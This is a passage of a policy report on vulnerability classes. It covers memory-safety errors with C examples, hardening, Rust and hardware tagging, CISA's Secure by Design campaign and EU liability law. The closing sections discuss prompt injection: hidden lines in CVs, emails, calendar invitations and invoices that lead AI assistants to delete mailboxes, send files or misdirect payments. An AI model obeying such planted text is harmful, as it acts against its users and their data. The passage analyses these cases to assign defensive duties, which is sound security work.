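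| Orange Book, recording threshold | 0.1 bits/s | 43 minutes | 2.5 years |

Limiting a leak to 1 bit per second gives a large document useful protection, but barely delays the theft of a key that might unlock thousands of documents. That comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's speed, because finding the key may take much longer than copying it. At 10 kilobytes per second, reading a laptop's 8 gigabytes of memory would take more than nine days.

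Setting a rate limit also requires knowing the fastest a channel can leak. Orange Book evaluators could estimate this by examining a system's design in detail. Outside researchers usually can't do that with a modern processor, because manufacturers keep much of its internal design secret. In 2018, Kocher and colleagues wrote that there was no way to know whether a given piece of code was safe across the processors then in use, let alone future ones.

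## How did the response to memory-unsafe code move from hardening to new languages?

Spectre could read a program's memory even when the code had no mistakes. Far more attacks exploit ordinary mistakes in C and C++ programs. *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* (Watson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) reports that these mistakes have accounted for about two-thirds of critical vulnerabilities in systems such as Windows, Linux and iOS for more than twenty years. The industry made the mistakes harder to exploit and gave programmers rules for avoiding them. More recently, some companies have begun writing new code in languages that prevent most of them.

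### Two kinds of memory error

The following C code stores a user's name next to a flag that marks administrators:

```c
struct account { char name[8]; int is_admin; };

struct account a = { "", 0 };
strcpy(a.name, input);
```

The name has eight bytes of space, but `strcpy` copies the whole input, however long it is. If someone enters `AAAAAAAA1`, the first eight characters fill the space and the ninth lands in `is_admin`, an error called a buffer overflow. C treats any nonzero value as true, so the user becomes an administrator.

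A use-after-free involves a pointer, which is a variable that holds a memory address:

```c
struct account *p = malloc(sizeof *p);  /* a guest logs in */
p->is_admin = 0;
free(p);                                /* the guest logs out */

char *message = malloc(sizeof *p);      /* this may reuse the same memory */
read_message(message, sizeof *p);

if (p->is_admin) show_admin_page();     /* the program uses the old pointer */
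```

`malloc` reserves memory and `free` releases it. The next request for the same amount often receives the memory just freed. The old pointer `p` still holds that address, so the program reads the last four characters of the attacker's message as `is_admin`.

The C and C++ standards classify both errors as *undefined behaviour*, so a compiler doesn't have to detect them or produce any particular result. Programmers must check the limits of every buffer and keep track of which memory is still in use. Leaving this work to programmers makes programs fast and gives them the direct control over hardware that an operating system needs, but one oversight in millions of lines may be enough for an attacker to exploit.

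### Four hardening measures

Attackers usually want to run their own code, which is more useful than changing a flag. The traditional method exploits the *stack*, where a program keeps each function's local variables and its return address. The return address is where the processor continues when the function ends. An attacker can replace it by overflowing a local variable.

To protect a function's return address, the compiler places a random number, called a stack canary, between the address and the local variables, and adds code that checks the number before the function returns. An overflow that runs along the stack changes the canary, and the program stops. The canary doesn't help if the attacker can choose an array index and write directly to the return address, or if the error is in memory from `malloc`. An attacker who can read the canary can also write it back unchanged during the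 overflow, so the check passes.

Non-executable memory blocks the next step, in which the processor runs machine code that the attacker supplied as input. The operating system marks each area of memory as writable or executable, but not both. Attackers responded with return-oriented programming, which links together short pieces of the program's own code. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), a survey of these attacks and defences, points out that no policy can block the running of this reused code, because the processor has to be able to run valid code. Browsers also need an exception to the writable-or-executable rule, since they turn JavaScript into machine code while a page is open.

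An attacker needs the addresses of those pieces to link them together. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) loads the program and its libraries at different addresses each time. It fails if the attacker can make the program reveal an address in a library, because the library's contents keep their positions relative to each other and the attacker can calculate the other addresses from that one. The same kinds of memory error that let an attacker write to memory can also leak addresses.

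Control-flow integrity (CFI) checks a jump, call or return before the processor follows it, and stops the program if the source code doesn't allow that destination. This defeats many return-oriented attacks but not *data-only attacks*, in which the program follows a permitted path with corrupted data. The `is_admin` overflow is a data-only attack, and none of the four measures stops it.

Szekeres and colleagues concluded in 2013 that attackers could defeat every protection then in use. Contestants at two hacking competitions had exploited Chrome four times in 2012. Researchers had developed stronger defences, but few reached products because they slowed programs too much or didn't work with existing code.

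Watson and colleagues report that memory-safety vulnerabilities have continued to appear at a roughly constant rate for over two decades. That rate is a poor measure of hardening, which makes errors harder to exploit but not less common. A better measure is whether attackers switched to other kinds of vulnerability, and mostly they did not. A 2023 guide by CISA and its partners, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, cites a Google analysis in which memory errors made up 67% of the *zero-day* vulnerabilities of 2021, those that attackers exploited before a fix was available. But hardening did make attacks more expensive. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) puts the cost of the spyware used against iPhones at millions of dollars to reach a small number of people.

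### Rules for writing C

Coding standards are meant to prevent the errors without replacing the language. MISRA C, which the car industry introduced in 1998, excludes risky features of C. One of its rules forbids `malloc` and `free`, so the use-after-free above could not occur in a program that followed it. This rule is practical for a brake controller, whose memory needs are known in advance, but not for a browser. Developers can depart from many of the rules if they document the reason.

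The SEI CERT C coding standard, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, allows `malloc` but forbids using memory after freeing it or forming pointers outside an array. These rules are correct, but programmers usually break them by accident.

ISO/IEC TS 17961, a 2013 technical specification for makers of analysis tools, lists rules for secure C code. A conforming tool must be able to diagnose violations of each rule, but it doesn't have to find every violation, because some errors can't be detected reliably. For example, whether an array index stays within bounds can depend on input and on everything the program did earlier, and no tool can decide this correctly for all programs. A practical tool must therefore miss some errors, flag some correct code, or do both. MISRA C labels each of its rules as decidable or undecidable for this reason.

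A customer can put these standards in a contract, and an auditor can check the tool's reports and the list of exceptions. But a clean report doesn't prove that the program has no memory errors. The American agencies similarly concluded in their June 2025 guide, quoted by ITPro, that coding standards and analysis tools reduce many of the risks but can't eliminate memory errors as effectively as a memory-safe language.

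### Languages that prevent the errors

In safe Rust, a program that tries to write past the end of an array stops before the write happens. An attacker may still be able to crash it, but can't use the overflow to change a neighbouring value.

Rust deals with use-after-free before the program runs. Each value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. The compiler rejects code that could refer to the value after that point. Java, Python and Go instead use a *garbage collector*, which frees memory only when the program can no longer reach it. The collector uses time and memory of its own, so these languages suit most applications but are unsuitable for many parts of an operating system.

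According to CPO Magazine, the June 2025 guide from CISA and the NSA, *Memory Safe Languages: Reducing Vulnerabilities in Modern Software Development*, accepts that rewriting existing code will often be impractical and suggests using safe languages first for new projects and new components. Rewrites can then focus on parts that attackers are likely to target, such as cryptography and the code that reads files. The guide also describes ways to make other languages safer where a safe language isn't feasible, according to the NSA's announcement (2025).

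To address the shortage of programmers, the guide also recommends that companies list safe languages in job requirements, which would encourage universities to teach them. The guide's recommendations are voluntary, although CISA had separately set manufacturers a deadline for publishing memory-safety roadmaps. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA and CISA Urge Adoption of Memory Safe Languages for Safety* reports that the agencies believe the remaining speed and compatibility problems can be overcome.

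### Android's results

Google has the best-documented results. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Google's Shift to Rust Programming Cuts Android Memory Vulnerabilities by 52%* (The Hacker News) reports that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over the same period, a drop of 52 percentage points. In November 2025, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time. Growth in other vulnerabilities can't fully explain the decline in share up to 2024, because the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell.

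Google achieved this without rewriting most of Android or giving up C++. Until 2023 its developers added more C++ than Rust, after subtracting deletions. Net additions of the two languages were about equal in 2024, and Rust's were slightly larger in 2025.

Writing new code in a memory-safe language can reduce the total number of memory errors in a system even if nobody rewrites the old code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has 1,000 undiscovered memory errors. Each year developers find and remove 20% of them, and new C++ code adds another 200, so the total stays at 1,000. If developers write part of the new code in Rust and only 100 new errors arrive each year, the total falls to about 660 after five years and eventually approaches 500. If new code adds no errors, about 330 remain after five years. The speed of the real decline depends on how fast old bugs disappear.

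Vander Stoep also compares the density of vulnerabilities in Android's Rust code with that in its C and C++ code. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. Google describes this as a reduction of more than 1,000 times.

The comparison favours Rust somewhat, because researchers have had many more years to find errors in the older code. The Rust figure is also based on a single bug, but if the same code contained nine more undiscovered bugs, the density would still be 500 times lower than for C and C++. Other changes at Google, such as better testing, may have contributed to the fall in Android's total, and there is no version of Android without Rust to compare it with. Those changes are unlikely to explain such a large gap in density.

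Rust also seems to have made development easier. Google's programmers needed about 20% fewer revisions for Rust changes than for C++ changes of similar size, and spent about 25% less time reviewing them. They withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Many of these programmers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but the work was not assigned at random, and the harder tasks may have stayed in C++.

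### Checks in hardware

Rust does not protect the C and C++ code that remains, but hardware can protect some of it by checking each memory access as the program runs.

Arm published its Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2019. When a program reserves memory, the system gives that memory and the pointer to it the same secret tag. The processor compares the two tags whenever the program uses the pointer, and a mismatch can stop the program. If neighbouring pieces of memory have different tags, the processor catches an overflow from one into the next. If the system changes the tag when memory is reused, the processor can also catch the use of an old pointer.

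The tag has four bits, according to 8kSec's *Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on iOS Deep Dive*, so it has at most 16 possible values, and an attacker who guesses at random has at least a 1 in 16 chance of passing one check. A wrong guess normally crashes the program, which may alert someone. But if the program restarts with new tags each time and nobody intervenes, the attacker has about an even chance of succeeding within 11 attempts.

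Apple found further weaknesses in the original design. One mode reported a wrong tag only after a delay, which gave an attacker time to act. The processor also didn't check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables. Researchers also showed that speculative execution could reveal the secret tags on Google's Pixel phones.

Memory Integrity Enforcement, which Apple introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, addresses these problems. It combines an improved version of Arm's tags, which the chip checks immediately, with software that keeps different types of data apart in memory. Apple also designed its chips so that tag values cannot influence speculation, and found a way to limit what the bounds-check variant of Spectre can reveal with little effect on performance. The protection covers the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. Apple's own attack team could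 not rebuild any of the earlier real-world attacks it tried against the system, even with new bugs. The team found that some errors survive, including an overflow within a single piece of reserved memory, though Apple calls these extremely rare.

In May 2026, the security firm Calif announced what it believes is the first public attack on the macOS kernel to survive the protection. The data-only attack started from an ordinary user account on a Mac with an M5 chip and gained full control of the machine. Calif's researchers found the bugs on 25 April with help from Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and had a working attack by 1 May. They withheld the technical details until Apple could fix the bugs, so outsiders can check little of the claim from the announcement alone. The attacker must also already be able to run a program on the Mac, which is a much easier starting point than a message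 sent to a stranger's iPhone.

Memory tagging also helps defenders find bugs. *MTE as a microscope* (Avraham and Ke, 2026) describes a crash caused by a timing error in the iPhone's networking code. On earlier devices, bugs like this left no trace.

CHERI, a processor design developed largely at the University of Cambridge, protects memory without relying on secrets. It replaces ordinary pointers with *capabilities*, the same idea that Hardy proposed for the confused deputy. Each capability contains an address, the limits of the memory it covers, and the permitted uses, such as reading or writing. The processor refuses any access outside those limits. It also keeps a hidden mark on each genuine capability and clears the mark if a program tries to forge or enlarge one. Protection against use-after-free needs additional software that finds and cancels old capabilities before the memory is reused.

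Protection is *deterministic* if it always stops the errors it covers, and *probabilistic* if an attacker can get through by guessing or learning a secret. Watson and colleagues classify ASLR and memory tagging as probabilistic and CHERI as deterministic. They fault CFI for covering too few kinds of attack. The table applies the distinction to the first example in this section.

| Measure | Type of protection | Does it stop the `is_admin` overflow? |
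|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | Probabilistic | No, because the overflow doesn't reach the canary |
| Non-executable memory | Deterministic, but only against injected code | No, because the attacker injects no code |
| ASLR | Probabilistic | No, because the flag always follows the name |
| CFI | Deterministic, but only for jumps, calls and returns | No, because the program takes a permitted path |
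| Memory tagging, including Apple's | Mostly probabilistic | No, because the name and flag share a tag |
| CHERI | Deterministic | Only with an optional setting that gives each field its own limits |
| Safe Rust | Deterministic | Yes |

CHERI is much further from reaching ordinary users than memory tagging is. It needs new processors, and the CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that most adopters were still evaluating the technology or running prototypes and early pilots. Most well-written C and C++ applications need little more than recompiling to use CHERI, according to the Linux news site LWN. The desktop software KDE needed changes to only 0.02% of its code, but kernels and other software that handles pointers in unusual ways need more work.

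### The objections

The most serious objection to moving to memory-safe languages is cost. Wallach (2026) cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines of code, or $1,000 a line, and several billion lines of C and C++ are in use. This is a good argument against rewriting everything, but hardly anyone proposes that. Wallach says the usual advice is to rewrite incrementally, though he notes that funding for rewriting older software is short. *A practical guide to transitioning to MSLs* (Vander Stoep, 2025) argues that writing new code in memory-safe languages brings large improvements without rewrites that take years.

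This leaves a lot of old code in place. ITPro's *Want developers to build secure software?* reports that Google expects some mature C++ to remain "for the foreseeable future". Automatic translation might reduce the work of replacing it. DARPA, the American defence research agency, has a programme called TRACTOR that uses language models and program analysis to translate old code into Rust.

Hardware protection also adds overhead. Robert Watson, who leads the CHERI work at Cambridge, has often heard that its overheads, such as 2–5% more memory traffic, would be unaffordable across a data centre. In Watson (2025), *Recent updates on CHERI and the CHERI Research Centre (CRC)*, he replies that the obstacle is now incentives, not technology. He has an obvious interest in CHERI's success, but his point about incentives applies equally to Rust, since customers rarely pay extra to prevent attacks.

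Another objection is that Rust isn't always safe. When code has to deal with hardware or call C code, programmers can mark it as `unsafe`, which lets them do things the compiler can't verify. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is marked this way. If those lines were as error-prone as Google's C and C++, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, but Google has found one. More may be undiscovered, but even 200 would be far fewer than the 5,000 expected if all of Android's Rust code had been written in C and C++.

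The one vulnerability Google found was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads images, and Google fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator had placed inaccessible areas around the buffer, so an attacker could not have exploited the overflow anyway. Google therefore continues to use hardening alongside Rust and is adding lessons on `unsafe` code to its training.

Some C++ developers would prefer to make their own language safer. Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, has proposed *safety profiles*, sets of rules that the compiler enforces when a programmer turns them on. A profile might ban arithmetic on pointers or add checks to array access. This would let companies keep their programmers and much of their code. Critics reply that use-after-free is the harder problem, because ordinary C++ code doesn't contain enough information for a compiler to prove that a pointer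 never outlives its memory. Rust requires programmers to supply that information. The committee that maintains C++ did not include profiles in C++26, so there are no results to compare with Android's. Watson and colleagues don't rule out the approach, since they count memory-safe subsets of C++ among the strong technologies.

### A standard for memory safety itself

A customer who wanted to require memory safety in a contract would have trouble defining it. In February 2025, Watson and 20 co-authors from universities and companies, including Google, Microsoft and Arm, proposed a standard that would provide shared definitions without favouring any one technology. A customer could then ask for "strong memory safety" and accept either Rust or C++ on CHERI hardware.

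They give examples of requirements that such definitions would make possible. A smartphone's operating system might need at least probabilistic protection for its pointers within five years and strong memory safety within fifteen. Network equipment shipped after 2034 might have to be strongly memory-safe. Under their candidate timeline, it would take until after 2037 for nearly all new systems to use deterministic protection.

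ETSI took up the work in September 2025 and has since released a public draft, TS 104 198. It divides memory safety into seven properties, according to Eftimakis, in *A new ETSI standard could rewrite the memory-safety debate*. Spatial safety, for example, rules out buffer overflows, and temporal safety rules out use-after-free. The draft also has five levels of assurance:

| Level | What it covers |
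|---:|---|
| 0 | Basic development practices in an unsafe language |
| 1 | Code review, analysis tools and automated testing |
| 2 | Enforcement by a safe language, formal proof, or protection in hardware or software |
| 3 | The same for outside components that the developer can control |
| 4 | The whole system, including the operating system and everything else its security depends on |

Levels 0 and 1 describe how developers work, much as the rules on phishing training describe what an employer provides. From level 2 up, the product itself has to enforce memory safety. An application written in Rust could reach level 2 while running on a C kernel, but the whole system would not reach level 4 unless something like CHERI protected the kernel.

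Eftimakis, who works for the CHERI Alliance, concludes that CHERI is the most practical route to the highest level, but this conclusion warrants caution while so few products use CHERI. The Safety Critical Systems Club, a British professional group, compares the levels to those in existing safety standards for aircraft and industrial equipment. It thinks regulators could use the memory safety levels to introduce memory safety gradually.

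Any requirement to reach a particular level would have to come from buyers or regulators, because the draft does not set one. Watson suggests that the definitions could contribute to requirements for operating systems under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

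## Who has to deal with a vulnerability class: users, operators or manufacturers?

ETSI has drafted levels for memory safety without specifying who has to reach them. In the United States, CISA has been asking manufacturers to take on that kind of work since 2023 through its Secure by Design campaign. The campaign relied on persuasion, and the federal government has since dropped a purchasing rule with a similar aim. The European Union has passed one law that will require manufacturers to secure their products and another that makes them pay for some of the harm caused by unsafe products.

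### The case for fixing the cause

A manufacturer can remove the cause of a vulnerability class once, in its own code. If it doesn't, every customer has to install updates, watch for attacks and clean up after them for as long as the product is in use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 organisations use a product and one class of flaw costs each of them $2,000 a year, or $20 million in total. If the manufacturer could remove the cause for $30 million, the savings would cover that in eighteen months, but they would go to its customers. The manufacturer could try to recover the money by charging more, but buyers can't easily tell which of two products has fewer flaws.

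Economists call a cost that falls on someone else an externality. CISA described this as a burden placed "disproportionately on the shoulders of consumers and small organizations", according to ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA’s Secure by Design Pledge*. The first of the three principles of CISA's Secure by Design campaign is that manufacturers should take ownership of their customers' security. The other two are openness about flaws and leadership from the top of the company.

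Fixing flaws one at a time also struggles to keep up with new code. The NCSC cites estimates from 1986 to 2019, all between 0.5 and 1 defect per thousand lines, and research that found the source code in systems doubling every three and a half years. At a constant defect rate, the number of defects would double at the same pace. This is only a rough argument, because the estimates come from different companies and most defects have nothing to do with security. Removing a cause of flaws can work better. The NCSC credits Microsoft's ban on `strcpy` and similar functions with a 41% fall in vulnerabilities between Windows XP and Windows Vista, though Microsoft made many other security changes in those years.

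### The case against

Removing the cause of a vulnerability class can cost more than leaving it in place. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) gives rewriting large C and C++ programs as an example. If the hypothetical product above had 500 customers instead of 10,000, recovering the $30 million would take thirty years.

Some remedies also make products slower, as with the fences that would have cut the speed of Chrome's JavaScript by nearly two-thirds. If only one browser maker accepted such a slowdown, it would lose users to its rivals. This is a reason to apply the same rule to all manufacturers, but the rule's benefits then have to justify the slowdown for all of them.

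Open-source software raises a different problem because volunteers write much of the code inside commercial products and give it away without a warranty. They have no sales revenue to pay for a rewrite, and some would probably stop publishing if they became liable for every use of their work. The usual answer is to place the duty on the company that sells the finished product. CISA and the FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) asks manufacturers to scan the open-source components they choose, contribute to their upkeep, and give customers free patches when someone finds an exploitable flaw in one.

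Companies also complained that CISA was trying to use the campaign to regulate software security without the authority to do so, Cybersecurity Dive reported in April 2025. They had some reason for suspicion, since the campaign grew out of a White House strategy to move the burden of security from users to large technology companies.

### What CISA asked for

CISA launched its pledge for software manufacturers in May 2024 with 68 signatories, and more than 250 companies had signed within a year. It covers business software and leaves out consumer goods and other physical products. Signatories promise a good-faith effort, over one year, towards seven goals:

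1. Get more customers to use multi-factor authentication.
2. Reduce the use of default passwords, which are the same on every copy of a product.
3. Reduce one or more whole classes of vulnerability.
4. Get more customers to install security patches.
5. Publish a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws.
6. Publish complete and timely CVE records.
7. Help customers gather evidence of intrusions, for example with free logs.

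The third goal of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* is the most relevant to vulnerability classes. According to Security Magazine, it calls for a "measurable reduction" in at least one class across the manufacturer's products. However, the manufacturer chooses the class and can demonstrate progress with a blog post or a published roadmap. CISA neither enforces the pledge nor verifies that companies keep it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA originally wanted firmer commitments but industry executives resisted them.

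CISA also published alerts, each on one vulnerability class or bad habit, such as SQL injection, operating-system command injection, or default passwords. In the SQL injection alert, CISA asked senior executives to order a formal review of their companies' code. Such an alert suits a class with a known remedy, because CISA can name the remedy and ask why a company hasn't adopted it.

*Product Security Bad Practices* uses stronger language, calling it "dangerous" to start a new product line for critical infrastructure in a memory-unsafe language if a safe one is readily available. For existing products, the first version, from October 2024, also called it dangerous for manufacturers not to publish a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026. After 78 public comments, CISA and the FBI revised the text in January 2025. The second version still calls the lack of a roadmap dangerous, but without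 naming a date, and recommends publishing one by the end of 2025. It exempts products whose support will end before 2030.

A roadmap has to show which code the manufacturer will deal with first, such as code exposed to the network, and how the plan will substantially reduce memory errors, but it doesn't have to promise to rewrite everything. The agencies state that the guide is not binding, so missing the deadline carried no penalty. Even so, Livesay (2025), in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, describes the guide as controversial because observers saw it as a possible basis for software liability. A court deciding whether a manufacturer was careless might well consider an official list of dangerous practices.

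It is hard to say how much the signatories achieved. Microsoft, Google and others publicised their work, and CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects such accounts, but the companies wrote them and CISA doesn't vouch for them. The companies also chose their own measures, so nobody can add up the results. Help Net Security says years of voluntary pledges have "underdelivered", and reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types of weakness that have been among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. That figure shows how little the earlier decades of advice had changed, but it is a poor test of the pledge because many of the exploited products were on sale before anyone signed it.

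### What Washington kept and dropped

Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who ran the campaign, announced their resignations in April 2025, early in the second Trump administration. Jack Cable had left by the end of the Biden administration. CISA's acting director said that the agency's approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles. Axios' *Top U.S. cyber agency keeps shrinking under Trump 2.0* (2025) reported that summer that CISA's budget probably left no room to expand the campaign. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) describes sweeping cuts to the agency's staff and funding.

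The larger change concerned purchasing. A 2022 White House memorandum required federal agencies to collect signed forms from software suppliers attesting that they followed secure development practices. This was stronger than the pledge, because a supplier that refused to sign could lose government business. In January 2025, President Biden ordered officials to write the process into the government's purchasing rules. President Trump's June 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), withdrew that instruction. According to the National Law Review, it kept the Cyber Trust Mark, a security label for products.

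The form itself became optional in January 2026, when Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, cancelled the 2022 memorandum and a companion policy, which he called "unproven and burdensome". Agencies may still ask for the form, or add a contract clause entitling them to a list of a product's software components. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that many in industry had already taken the earlier withdrawal as a sign that the administration disliked the form.

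Vought's complaint is partly right, since a signed form, like a training record, proves little. But his memorandum also makes each agency head "ultimately responsible" for the security of the software on that agency's network, which returns the main responsibility to the customer. A large department can demand evidence from its suppliers, while a small agency may have to accept whatever they offer.

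CISA continued to argue for the opposite approach. It promoted memory-safe languages under the Secure by Design name in June 2025. In July 2026 one of its senior officials said that new guidance on reporting flaws supported the initiative (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). A month later, in a review of vulnerabilities, the agency again called on software producers to eliminate common classes and to publish roadmaps for those they couldn't yet eliminate. Lord and Zabierek have set up their own software safety organisation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*). The federal government therefore still gives the advice, but it has given up most of its means of making suppliers follow it.

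### Forgivable and unforgivable flaws

Manufacturers can't reasonably be blamed for every flaw, so a policy that holds them responsible needs a way to tell negligence from bad luck. *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities* (Christey, 2007) proposed judging a flaw by how easily an attacker could find it. A vulnerability was unforgivable if the most obvious attack on the most heavily used part of a program would reveal it. According to Help Net Security, CISA's 2026 review concludes that three of today's ten most common weakness types would already have counted as unforgivable in 2007.

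The NCSC's method of January 2025 instead measures how easily the developer could have prevented the flaw. An analyst scores each remedy for cost, familiarity and feasibility, then adds up the scores. A total of 3 or 4 counts as easy, 5 or 6 as medium, and 7 to 9 as hard. A vulnerability is unforgivable if at least one remedy is easy.

In the worked example, the analyst compares a vendor's product before and after the vendor repaired an SQL injection vulnerability. The vendor had made three changes:

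- It replaced queries built by joining text with a safer SQL library, which scores 6.
- It removed the function that collected variables from the user, which scores 5.
- It cleared variables before using them, which the NCSC counts as checking input and scores 3.

The NCSC calls the vulnerability unforgivable because the third change was easy, even though the flaw had been difficult to find. The verdict is right but the reason for it is odd, since the method measures how hard a remedy is to apply and leaves out how well it works. The safe library is the change that can remove the whole class, yet the NCSC rates it only medium for ease, because it scores all kinds of libraries together and includes licensing costs. Checking input is easy but, as CISA and the FBI have warned, attackers can often get round it.

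That omission matters much more for prompt injection. The NCSC has not scored prompt injection, so the figures below are this report's own, based on the NCSC's scale.

| Remedy | Cost | Knowledge | Feasibility | Total | Effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Make the model reliably separate instructions from data | – | – | – | No known method | Would remove the class |
| Block known attack phrases | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3, easy | Stops attackers who reuse those phrases |
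| Withhold tools and permissions the task doesn't need | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4, easy | Limits the harm |
| Lower the model's privileges whenever it reads a stranger's text | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7, hard | Blocks some actions completely, but makes the assistant less useful |

Applied mechanically, the NCSC's rule would make every successful prompt injection unforgivable, because blocking known attack phrases is easy. That would be unfair to a developer whose filter blocked old attacks but missed a new one. The rule makes more sense if it counts only remedies that would have prevented the particular harm.

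On that basis, whether a flaw is forgivable depends on whether the developer could reliably have prevented the harm. If a hidden line in a CV misleads a model about the candidate, the flaw is forgivable because the developer had no reliable way to prevent that. If an assistant built to summarise email also has permission to delete the whole mailbox, and a stranger's message makes it do so, the model has made the same mistake. But this flaw is unforgivable because the developer could have withheld the delete permission, which summaries don't need.

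Manufacturers can be expected to act even on forgivable flaws. For example, use-after-free is forgivable under the NCSC's rule, but CISA asks manufacturers for a roadmap to eliminate it. CISA's pledge also accepts roadmaps for other vulnerability classes, so a model developer could publish one for prompt injection. The roadmap could set out planned limits on what agents may do, but the developer couldn't honestly give a date for eliminating prompt injection.

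### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, turns much of this advice into law. It applies to hardware and software sold in the EU, including remote services that the manufacturer provides and the product needs to work. It covers an agent that people install on a computer, but probably not a chatbot they reach only through a website. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers that break the core security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

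For a class without a fix, the two most important of those requirements are that manufacturers supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and design them to reduce the impact of incidents. Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) adds that suppliers operating in the EU will need a published policy for receiving reports of flaws, which CISA's pledge only requests.

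The Act treats open-source software much as CISA does. It exempts people who publish code outside a commercial activity, gives lighter duties to foundations that support open-source projects, and requires a manufacturer to take due care with any open-source component it builds into a product.

It is unclear what the first requirement means for prompt injection. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and calls it "exploitable" if an adversary could effectively use it under practical conditions. A language model's tendency to follow instructions in an email seems to fit both definitions, and every manufacturer knows about it. Read that way, the Act would ban any agent that reads email, as well as almost every fast processor, since chip makers know that speculative execution can leak data.

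Legislators probably did not intend that, and the text gives a way to avoid it, because the requirement applies where relevant and on the basis of the manufacturer's own risk assessment. It more plausibly concerns known ways to attack a particular product, though no court has yet tested that reading. Under that reading, if a tester showed that a hidden line in a calendar invitation made an assistant send the user's files to a stranger, the manufacturer would have to close that route before selling the product. It could, for example, use ordinary software to stop the assistant from sending files to new addresses. Training the model to refuse that one invitation would hardly be enough, because a reworded invitation might still work.

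Even under this reading, the manufacturer must decide what attack success rate makes a vulnerability exploitable, which is difficult because the Act sets no threshold. Someone who can send thousands of emails can exploit a vulnerability even if the attack works only once in 500 attempts. The duty to reduce the impact of incidents is easier to apply because it assumes that some attacks will succeed. An assessor can check whether a hijacked assistant could empty a mailbox or only misreport one message.

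The Act's reporting duty starts earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is released. Because a mitigating measure is enough, a manufacturer can complete a report on an attack whose cause it can't remove. But if each successful prompt injection counted as a new exploited vulnerability, the authorities could receive many reports of the same weakness.

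### Liability for harm

The Cyber Resilience Act mainly covers what manufacturers do before an attack and how they respond to one, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation afterwards. Member states have to apply the directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage from a defective product even if it wasn't negligent.

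A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must take relevant cybersecurity requirements into account, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could help a claimant. An attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would be of little use against a claim about prompt injection, because security bodies have described the problem publicly for years.

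A claimant would still have to show that the product was defective. A manufacturer could argue that people can't expect an assistant to resist every attack when no developer knows how to build one that does. That argument is a stronger defence of the model's mistake than of an unnecessary permission that made the mistake harmful, much as in the adapted NCSC test.

The directive also covers only some kinds of harm, and only to individuals. If an injected instruction made an assistant delete a family's photographs, the family could claim for the destroyed data. A leak of their private emails would not by itself give them a claim under the directive, though data protection law might. A company that paid a false invoice would have to rely on its contract or other national law.

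### Four parties and one injection

A language-model product usually involves several parties. Suppose one company trains a model, a second builds an invoice assistant with it, a third uses the assistant in its accounts department, and an employee there approves the payments. An attacker hides an instruction in an invoice, and the money goes to the wrong account. Each of the three companies, as well as the employee, could have made the loss less likely.

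ETSI's standard for AI security divides the work by role. A "Developer" creates or adapts a model or system, a "System Operator" deploys or maintains one, a "Data Custodian" controls the data, and "End-users" are the employees and consumers who use the model or system. One organisation can have several roles. The first two companies in the example are both Developers, because the standard doesn't separate model makers from application makers. The table adds that separation and assigns ETSI's duties accordingly.

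| Party | What it controls | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model is trained and tested | Test the model before release; report threats it cannot resolve |
| Application builder | Which text and tools the model receives | Assess outside components; repeat evaluations of the model; limit permissions |
| Operator | Accounts, data and spending limits | Test before deployment; apply controls that fit its tolerance for risk; log actions; inform users |
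| User | The task, and sometimes the final approval | Protect sensitive data |

The economic argument for Secure by Design still applies even though nobody can remove the cause. Better training by the model developer helps every product that uses the model. The builder can protect all its customers by blocking payments to new accounts by default. The operator knows how large its normal payments are, so it can set a sensible limit. The employee can protect only the payment on the screen and sees only what the assistant displays.

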